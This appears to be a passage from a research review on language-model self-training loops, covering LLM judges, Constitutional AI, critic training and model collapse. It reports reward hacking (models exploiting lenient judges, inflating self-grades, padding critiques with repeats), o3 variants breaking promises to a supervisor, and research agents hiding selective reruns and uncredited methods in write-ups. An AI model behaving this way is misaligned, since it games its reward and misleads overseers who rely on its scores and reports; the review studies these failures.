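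Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning when it wrote answers. This kept its accuracy low, so the judge had many wrong answers to catch. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The final gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy was 0.735.

The size of the gap depends on two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate combines the right and wrong answers that it accepts:

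pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

In one of the three runs, which Zhou labels seed 0, the trained model's judge accepted 0.965 of right answers and 0.906 of wrong ones. Its false-negative rate was therefore 0.035. With accuracy at about 0.20, the gap in this run was

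0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035 ≈ 0.72

Out of 1,000 answers, 200 would be right, and the judge would accept 193 of those and about 725 of the 800 wrong ones. Before self-training, the judge in this run accepted almost the same share of right answers (96.4%) but only 65.1% of wrong ones. So almost all of the rise in its pass rate came from accepting more wrong answers.

To test whether this happened because the judge became more lenient as its weights changed, Zhou had the original judge, with its weights frozen, grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, with a clean structure but bad arithmetic.

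When Zhou let the model reason at length, it started with an accuracy of 0.836 on a related set of problems, and the gap after self-training was only 0.086. The gap was small because few answers were wrong, even though the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model started at 0.893, the gap was slightly negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

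Zhou derives from the equation that the gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. This holds for any judge, since a pass rate cannot exceed one, so the limit does not explain why judges fail. It does show that a bad judge can do the most damage on problems that are hard for the model, where most of its answers are wrong. People are also less likely to have an answer key for these problems.

Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, and the failure appeared in three of the runs. In those three, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points without any real change in accuracy. The pass rate did not rise in the other two.

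### Why more judges did not help

If one judge has blind spots, an obvious remedy is to require several judges to agree. Zhou had two models from other companies, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, judge the Qwen answers from the seed-0 run as well.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
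| All three together | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if their mistakes were unrelated | 24% | 47% |

The last row multiplies the three judges' separate rates of accepting wrong answers, which shows how often all three would accept one if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes overlapped even before self-training, so requiring agreement caught fewer wrong answers than that row implies. Self-training then raised all three rates. By the end, even judges with unrelated mistakes would have let through almost half of the wrong answers.

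Zhou argues that the judges' mistakes overlap because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. If half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others, each judge accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because they all respond to plausibility, the figure is 36.5%, and it rises to 73% if training makes every wrong answer look plausible. A majority vote or an average has the same weakness, because making an answer more plausible to every judge can only help it pass.

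Training with the three judges' unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73% over three runs. A larger judge that played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%, so the model had not just learned the quirks of the three judges.

### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to work out the solution itself and reject the answer if unsure, its false-positive rate was still 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when Zhou required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before comparing the two, and to accept the answer only if they matched. The judge could see the answer it was marking in both versions.

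A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge could solve about 93% of them, which means its false-positive rate should have been at most 0.07. The actual rate was 0.719, so the judge could not have been following its instructions to solve each problem independently and then compare answers. Zhou concludes that the answer it was shown was influencing its own solution.

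The method also prevented the inflated scores when used as a training reward. In one version, the judge had to solve the problem before seeing the answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. However, the model's accuracy did not improve much.

This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge often could because it was allowed to reason, unlike the model writing the answers. In a separate experiment without training, judges picked from 16 programs for each task, and Zhou compared their verdicts with the results of running the programs. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. This method may help least on the problems where a model most needs outside help.

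The maths experiments also relied on answers that can be checked for a match. Two good essays on the same question can be completely different, so a judge that wrote its own essay first would still have to decide whether the other essay was good.

### Known answers for a few prompts

In Zhou's experiments, the loop inflated scores without teaching the model much. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) got real gains at first in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained another small Qwen model on GSM8K and let it write out its reasoning. After each answer, they asked the model, "Is the answer correct?" and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained with the known answers.

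The starting points may explain the difference. Rentschler and Roberts began with a base model that had not yet learned to use its abilities reliably, so even imperfect feedback could help it do so. Zhou had restricted the model's reasoning, which left it less room to improve. Training Zhou's model on the known answers raised accuracy by only about 0.03.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training for much longer. The reward kept rising, but accuracy dropped sharply. The model's solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or stating that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers suggest that the judge was biased towards agreeing and that the model had learned to exploit this.

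Averaging the verdicts of four judges, including the model itself, made the reward rise more smoothly but did not stop accuracy from collapsing. Freezing the judge would not necessarily have helped either. In shorter tests, results were similar whether the judge was a frozen copy of the model or one that changed during training, and accuracy began to fall with two other frozen judges. In terms of the interface scale, both a self-regulating loop with a fixed judge and a self-modifying loop can fail.

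Adding a small number of known answers worked much better. For some training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer before asking whether the model's answer was right. Accuracy stayed stable over the long run when 10% of prompts had known answers, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

The logarithm in the reward may explain how so few known answers could outweigh all the other prompts. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, which increases the reward by only about 0.095. On a prompt with a known answer, the judge might give a wrong response a "Yes" probability of only 0.0001, for a reward of about −9.2. That penalty would cancel the gain on about 97 other prompts. These numbers are only an illustration, and Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation.

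The known answers are only partly an outside check, because a judge still has to compare them with the model's answers, and that judge may be the model itself. They also covered the same kind of problem as the rest of the training data. A few known answers to maths problems might not stop a model from exploiting its judge when it writes essays.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related remedy for a model that learns to predict what a computer environment will return. Its developers found that the model could earn rewards from the judge by praising its own output, so they based part of the reward on a fixed-rule program, which the judge's biases cannot affect. Where the output had only one correct value, they also told the judge to require an exact match, so that self-praise earned no reward.

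Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also teach it bad reasoning. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave models the correct answer with each training problem, then random answers at test time. Models trained only for correct answers had learned to justify whatever answer they received, whether a program or the model itself had judged correctness. Another model was trained to judge whether its own solution led logically from the question to an answer, even an incorrect one, and was rewarded based on that judgment. It solved over 80% of the test problems despite the misleading answers. For this purpose, the model's judgment of its reasoning was a better reward than the answer key.

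### When the grade is the reward

The loops described so far reward a model for writing answers that its judge will like. A model can get a high reward even more easily if it writes the score itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of success instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats kept stimulating themselves through electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres.

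Each model did a task, and in two of the three versions it then graded its own work between 0 and 1. In the first version, that grade was the reward. In the second, the reward came from a separate measure of accuracy. The third had no self-grading. The first two used the same instructions, so comparing them shows the effect of using the model's own grade as its reward.

The effect was largest when Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Accuracy here meant overlap with a reference summary. When the model's own grade was the reward, the reward reached about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When accuracy was the reward and the model did not grade itself, both were about 0.20. A good summary can score low on this measure, but that cannot explain such a large difference between the two versions.

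The model also overrated its summaries when its grades did not count. The grades then exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when they counted. So ignoring the grades removed the incentive to inflate them but did not make them accurate. Grades were less inflated for classifying film reviews, exceeding accuracy by about 0.20 even when they counted. The other model, Mistral-7B, reached 0.75 accuracy on simple arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit its reward at the same time.

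This shortcut is less direct in Yuan and colleagues' loop, because the training pairs contain answers but not the judgments, so the loop never rewards giving a high score. If the model gave every answer full marks, the loop would discard every pair as a tie. Ranking answers to the same prompt protects against a judge that scores them all too high, but not against one that scores convincing mistakes above correct answers.

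### Testing the lesson about measures of success

A self-regulating interface that counts only errors may keep menus that its user is avoiding, which suggests that self-regulation works only as well as its measure of success. The best test of this in language models is to change only the measure. Zhou did this by replacing the judge's verdict with the known answers. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the judge's pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. With the known answers, accuracy rose slightly and the pass rate hardly moved relative to accuracy. Africa and Ting's comparison supports the lesson in the same way.

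The problem can also arise when a model doesn't judge its own answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a search agent, a model that looks up information to answer questions. Its reward gave partial credit for answers that were close to the correct one. The reward held steady at 0.50, so it did not reflect the drop in exactly correct answers from 26.8% to 19.9%.

A bad measure may be more dangerous in training than in an interface. The university database chooses between commands and menus, so a misleading error count can at worst make it keep the wrong one. A language model can produce an enormous range of answers, and training searches that range for high scores, so it is likely to find answers that exploit any weakness in the judge. This is an inference from how the systems work, and no experiment has compared them directly.

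The lesson does not always hold, because a model can improve even with a poor measure. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models wrong answer keys for some training problems. Some Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science. For Llama models on mathematics and Qwen models on graph problems, results got worse once half or more of the answers were wrong. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to earlier training, in which the successful models had seen a lot of relevant material. They also cite studies in which random rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones.

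The kind of error probably matters as well as the amount. If the answer key for a problem is a random wrong number, few of the model's answers will match it, so the model learns little from that problem. But a judge that consistently accepts convincing mistakes can teach the model to make them. Another exception comes from He and colleagues, who found that training on the model's own majority answers to a small set of problems avoided collapse and could help even when those answers were initially wrong.

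A model can score well on a good measure without having learned the right thing. It might do what its designers want, or it might do whatever it expects the grader to reward, and its scores will be the same as long as the two agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these motives apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

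Both copies then did a coding task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but breaking the promise would let them finish. With a late version of o3, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

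This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to follow the grader, even against its developers' wishes. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The grader was also separate from the model. A model that judges its own answers might predict the grader's preferences more easily, but Højmark and colleagues did not test such a model.

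## Does a model's critique of its own work correct its errors?

A training loop can use a score to choose between two answers, whereas a critique describes what is wrong with an answer. If a model gives its own essay two out of five, the loop can only keep or discard the essay. If the model writes that the third paragraph contradicts the first, it can then rewrite the third paragraph. The loop can train the model on the rewritten essay, or train it to write better critiques.

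### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's early assistants often refused to answer controversial questions, because the people who compared their answers had rewarded evasiveness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to train an assistant that would engage with harmful requests and explain its objections. They did this without human labels of which answers were harmful. Instead they wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution. The method has five steps:

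1. The model writes a draft. It starts out trained only to be helpful, and the prompt is designed to elicit something harmful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The model criticises the draft. An instruction asks it to identify ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. It replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
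3. The model revises the draft. A second instruction asks it to remove the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the hacking. The model can repeat the cycle, with a principle drawn at random each time.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and the final revisions, leaving out the drafts and critiques.
5. A model supplies preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers combine these choices with human preferences about helpfulness, train a reward model on both, and use it for reinforcement learning.

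Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants, so the evidence of success came from people rather than from the model itself. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the new assistant less harmful than ones trained on human labels. The comparison may have favoured it a little, because the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Bai and colleagues also found that repeated revision made answers progressively less harmful, and that asking for a critique before a revision worked better than asking for the revision alone.

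The wifi example suggests why this works. The model already had the knowledge it needed to object to the hacking, but used it only when instructed to look for harm. The critique was also limited to what the instruction covered. The draft names an app, VeryEasyHack, that the researchers made up for the example, and the critique doesn't address whether it exists. A principle about accuracy might lead the model to check, but the model would still need the information to answer correctly.

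Bai and colleagues wanted the principles to make training easier to understand, much as Kay wanted users to be able to read their user models. Ten principles are easier to understand than tens of thousands of preference labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. However, the assistant learns a model's interpretation of those principles, which is harder to inspect. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

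More recent systems still use a written standard but often score each criterion separately. The judge for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, for example, scores each output for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Other researchers have focused on training the critic, which in Constitutional AI was just a model following instructions.

### When revising makes answers better

A revision can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right at first. Revising fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones. Then

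new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

and revising helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than ah. If revising fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy improves to 62%. A model that starts at 90% drops to 83%, because it has far more right answers to spoil. The same quality of critique can therefore help on hard problems and do harm on easy ones.

A critic that misses errors limits f. After self-training, the judge in one of Zhou's experiments accepted 90.6% of wrong answers, so a model that revised only the answers this judge rejected would leave those errors unchanged. The judge caught many more errors when it had to commit to its own solution first, but only on problems it could solve.

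A model can fail to correct its own work even on a long project, which gives it more chances to catch mistakes. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes a test in which Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two machine-learning papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade its work. For each paper, the system had six days, $3,000 of computing credit and software that simulated peer review. It caught its own fabrications and did not exploit loopholes, but the two projects scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The system settled on its hypotheses too early, failed to backtrack when a method didn't work, reviewed itself too leniently, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little.

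One plausible reason for this pattern is that the system can detect a fabricated result by checking it against the record of the experiments, but has no such record to show that a hypothesis was not worth pursuing.

A model that reviews its own work leniently may be just as lenient with everyone else's, so leniency alone does not prove that it favours its own. Africa and Ting's models overrated their own summaries even when the grades didn't count, but they graded no one else's summaries. To test for this preference, researchers would need to have a model grade its own answers and equally good ones from another model. Such a preference would lower both h and f in the formula, because the model would seldom spoil a good draft but would also leave bad ones uncorrected.

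### Training a better critic

Researchers often train critics on pairs of answers. The critic writes a critique of both, then picks the better one, and its reward depends only on whether people made the same choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that critics can too easily earn this reward by luck. In mathematics, bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number, but a critic that guesses between two answers will be right half the time. If it has a sound reason for 60% of its choices and guesses the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices will be lucky.

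In one example, a critic compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It labels both as factually correct and ranks the first higher for its structure. A human reviewer also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The critic receives the full reward even though it missed those errors.

Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a smaller model trained as a critic. They counted a critique as flawed if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that its main points did not sufficiently match those of a critique written by a person, so a sound but unusual critique could be counted as flawed. However, when the researchers tested several methods against their own labels for 49 critiques, this method agreed with 45 of the labels.

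Gemini agreed with only 36 of the 49 labels when asked directly whether each critique was correct. The smaller GPT-5 mini agreed with 24 when asked directly and 42 when it could compare the critique with one written by a person. Adding a second model to check the critic may therefore help much less than giving that second model a reliable reference to compare with.

Wang and colleagues used this comparison as part of the reward. A critic gets 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if its main points also match a person's. With a 7-billion-parameter critic, the bonus raised average accuracy across their benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%.

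Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples had human critiques, so another model, MetaRM, learned to predict the bonus for the rest. When MetaRM was frozen, its predictions got worse as the critic's writing changed. Regular updates on the examples with human critiques kept it accurate, but a version that updated more aggressively did worse than the frozen one. This resembles the interface experiments in which moderate learning rates worked best, although here MetaRM was also learning from human critiques that the critic could not change.

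Wang and colleagues tested whether better critiques lead to better answers, starting with answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In one test, a critic picked the best of eight answers. In another, a critic wrote critiques of two promising answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new answer using only the changes the critiques called for.

| | Maths | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
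| Original answers | 62.9% | 77.1% | 3.4% |
| Best of eight, critic trained on choices alone | 66.0% | 75.0% | 4.3% |
| Best of eight, critic also trained on human critiques | 67.6% | 86.0% | 4.6% |
| Revised, critic trained on choices alone | 67.0% | 82.3% | 6.6% |
| Revised, critic also trained on human critiques | 68.4% | 87.2% | 7.0% |

The revisions were better than the original answers, but this is not evidence that the DeepSeek model could have made them itself. Gemini is a much stronger model and may have noticed problems that the critiques missed, despite its instructions. The comparison between critics is more informative because Gemini revised the same pairs of answers for both. Better critiques added about five percentage points in programming and much less elsewhere.

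The programming results also show that a weak critic can lower accuracy. The original answers were 77.1% accurate. When the critic trained on choices alone picked from two answers, accuracy fell to 76.3%. It fell further, to 75.8% with four answers and 75.0% with eight, because more options gave the critic more chances to prefer a bad program.

### How models exploit the reward for a critique

A model can also learn to exploit a reward for good critiques. Wang and colleagues first rewarded the critic for recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that it also made. The critic learned to write too many critiques, since an extra point could raise recall but never lower it. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

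They switched to a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's points that match the reviewer's:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reviewer makes two points and the critic makes ten, including both of the reviewer's. Recall is 1 but precision is 0.2, so F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 that the critic must exceed to get the bonus.

After longer training, the critic exploited this measure by repeating identical critiques. For example, if a critic made one point that matched and one that didn't, precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.5, just short of the bonus. If it repeated the matching point three more times and the program counted each copy separately, precision would rise to 0.8 and F1 to 0.62, enough for the bonus even though the critic had identified nothing new. In the actual training runs, the critiques grew excessively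 long, and their reward kept rising while the critic's choices got worse. Wang and colleagues then instructed the model that measured similarity to check for repetition first.

The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* predicts what a computer will return. Its predictions included praise for their own quality, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeated terms from the judge's instructions.

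The fixed-rule check that its developers added could do little on its own, because it applied to only some of the data and they combined the judge's marks and the check in a ratio of nine to one. If that ratio gives the weights for a single answer, failing the check lowers the score by 2.5 points out of 25, while praise that raises all five of the judge's marks by one point adds 4.5. This may be why the developers also required exact matches where there was only one right output. They also removed the model's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction, so that praise in the reasoning could not affect the score.

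Splitting the standard into five marks had another advantage. The developers had also tried asking the judge whether an output could plausibly have come from a real computer. Training with its answer as the reward made little progress, because the judge often rejected predictions almost identical to the real output.

### Judging research ideas

Critiquing work is harder when there is no known correct answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a judge's preference for a particular model's writing would not favour either proposal in a pair.

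Ten researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their individual preferences agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was highly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

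Claude Fable 5 matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The lowest of the other models matched them about 41% of the time, and none of them did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 was also the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

Agreement with experts is only a proxy for good judgment, since the experts might be wrong about which projects would succeed. They also had only 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time for a considered opinion, and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. More time and better tools might improve both the experts' judgments and the model's.

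Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, while a separate program wrote the code and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best human attempts with less than half the experimental computing power, though this estimate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times). *TasteVal* used different tasks and newer models, so it does not prove that feedback from experiments made the difference. But a model that sees an experiment fail does not need its own critique to discover that the idea was bad.

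### Does the critique give the real reason?

Students often had trouble finding or using Tutor's explanations, but those explanations listed the stored answers that had changed the lesson. A model's critique is more text from the model, and even a readable, sensible critique may have no connection to the score or revision that follows.

Some critiques are too vague to explain a choice. Wang and colleagues found that the critic trained only on choices relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", which could apply to almost any decent answer. The critic also trained on human critiques used more specific words, such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". It used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the critic trained only on choices.

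A model can give a specific reason for its output and still be wrong about the cause. Researchers can check the reason by changing something that might have influenced the model and seeing whether its output changes. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order in which a model saw two proposals, its stated probability of preferring one of them shifted by up to 25 percentage points. A justification that discussed only the proposals' merits would therefore have left out part of the cause.

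In another case, the models' justifications helped Baig and colleagues find a problem they could fix. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the instructions told the judges not to focus on how well it did so. But when two proposals answered the same question, the justifications suggested that the judges had chosen on this basis 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions were different. After the researchers removed the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points. This was a small test, with only 18 such pairs, and it does not show that every justification was accurate.

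The evidence is also mixed for critiques that lead to revisions. Bai and colleagues found that a critique improved the revision, which suggests that critiques have some effect, but the extra writing might have helped regardless of which faults the critique named. Wang and colleagues' revision test is stronger, because changing the critic changed the quality of the final answers. A more direct test would replace a critique with one that names a different fault, then check whether the revision fixes that fault instead.

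A model can also recognise a fault in its work and not report it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training technique. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human-developed technique that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain once they adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

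When progress stalled, both models reran nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. Transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results, but neither corrected it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and for only some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up at all.

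Both write-ups also gave detailed explanations of the new mechanisms, which had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human technique in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Its write-up did not name the technique, though the model had searched the code for it. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the behaviour in the main experiment was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

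They could find these omissions because they had the transcripts and the code as well as the write-ups. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that an automated reviewer of research papers cannot be trusted on its own, and that also reviewing a project's artifacts exposes more failures. A training loop that rewarded research based only on write-ups could reward a model for rerunning an experiment until the numbers looked good and then leaving out the reruns.

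## What happens when a model trains on data it wrote itself?

Scores and critiques affect training indirectly, by determining which answers a model learns from. In many loops the model also writes the training data. Anything missing from that data may be missing from the next model, which writes the data for the one after that.

The best-known danger of training a model on its own output is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues defined it as a degenerative process in which the data that one generation of models writes pollutes the training set of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

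Limited samples alone can cause this, as *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, then reweights it to match the results. There is a 73% chance that at least one number never comes up. Any missing number then has a probability of zero, so it can't come up in later rounds. After enough rounds of rolling and reweighting, the die will always land on the same number.

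Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model generate a replacement for the whole training set, 64 tokens at a time, and trained the next model on it. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, while training on model-written text raised later models' perplexity by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

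When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. But those runs made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not account for the whole difference.

### A bell curve that learns from itself

Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1. It fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. It then draws the next 100 numbers from the fitted curve, and repeats. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. The fit therefore comes out slightly too narrow on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n, or 0.99. After t rounds,

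expected variance = 0.99ᵗ

so about 37% is left after 100 rounds.

That figure is an average, and a few runs with unusually large variances pull it up. The median run would have only about 13% left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what is likely to happen in a single run, because nobody can afford to train a large language model many times and average the results. A theorem by Shumailov and colleagues shows that an average can hide collapse. When the variance estimate divides by 99 instead of 100, the expected variance stays constant, but the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one.

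Now suppose ten of the 100 numbers in every round come from the original curve. If the current variance is v, the next expected variance is

0.99 × (0.9v + 0.1)

ignoring any drift in the mean. This settles where v = 0.099/0.109, or about 91%. Including the drift raises the figure to about 95%, because a fitted curve that has wandered away from the original makes the combined sample more spread out.

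A language model is far more complicated than the bell curve in this example, and its developers can keep old data and use much larger samples. With a million numbers per round, the expected loss would be one millionth. The example's most important omission is filtering. Suppose the program draws a large sample but keeps only the higher half. In one round, the mean rises by 0.8 standard deviations and the variance falls to 36% of its previous value. This is an improvement if higher numbers represent better answers, but a failure if a faulty judge merely prefers them. The variance falls by the same amount either way, so a loss of variety does not by itself show that a loop is failing.

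### Adding new data to the old

In the first experiments on model collapse, new data usually replaced the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's data to all the earlier data. They trained sequences of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Later models got worse at predicting the original kind of story when new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as the first model or better when the stories accumulated.

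Accumulating stories also gave later models more data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained some models on equally large sets of only new stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps even when models wrote it.

A simpler mathematical model helps explain the difference. If new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. If the data accumulates, generation i contributes 1/i of the training set and adds about 1/i² as much error as the first. The total is then roughly proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each generation trains only on new data but the set grows each time, generation i adds about 1/i as much error as the first, and the total grows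 slowly but without limit.

Even with accumulation, models that produced pictures of faces got slightly worse with each generation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

### What counts as collapse?

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some define it as a rise in average error, others as a loss of variety or rare cases, and others as the appearance of content unlike anything in the original data. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same evidence shows collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

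Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined Shumailov and colleagues' theorem that the fitted bell curves end up, on average, arbitrarily far from the original. The curves' variance shrinks to zero, but the distance grows because their mean wanders at random.

They also considered how long collapse would take. If a die has N equally likely faces and each round uses D rolls, the expected number of rounds until only one face is left is proportional to D log N. They argue that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. They expect average performance to hold up as long as synthetic data accumulates alongside real data. They also expect models to lose some rare cases, but do not know how many or how quickly.

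This forecast is about pretraining on the web, and it is less reassuring for self-training loops. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop trained on only a few thousand pairs of answers in each round, replaced them in the next, and started each round from the previous model. This setup is closer to the experiments in which models got worse. But the loop also selected its data, which Shumailov and colleagues' experiments did not.

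The dispute has continued. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse, and cites evidence that larger models and datasets can make it worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that collapse depends on where the data comes from. In its mathematical framework, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model learns only from stable sources. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows that methods resembling data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering work in some theoretical settings and fail in others.

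### When a model sets its own tasks

Many self-training loops select their data. The simplest, such as STaR, keep only answers that pass a check. In self-play, the model also writes the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes small Python programs and sets itself tasks based on them, such as predicting a program's output. A Python interpreter runs each program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same result.

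*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) builds on the code for R-Zero, in which a Challenger sets problems for a Solver. It samples eight answers from the Solver and rewards the Challenger for questions that leave the Solver uncertain. The Challenger trains for five steps, then the Solver for ten. The Solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever a new batch of harder questions arrives. This looks like hunting, except that the designers want the questions to keep changing. Another successor, *Dr. Zero* (2026), applies the approach to search agents and reports that they can match or beat agents trained on curated questions and answers.

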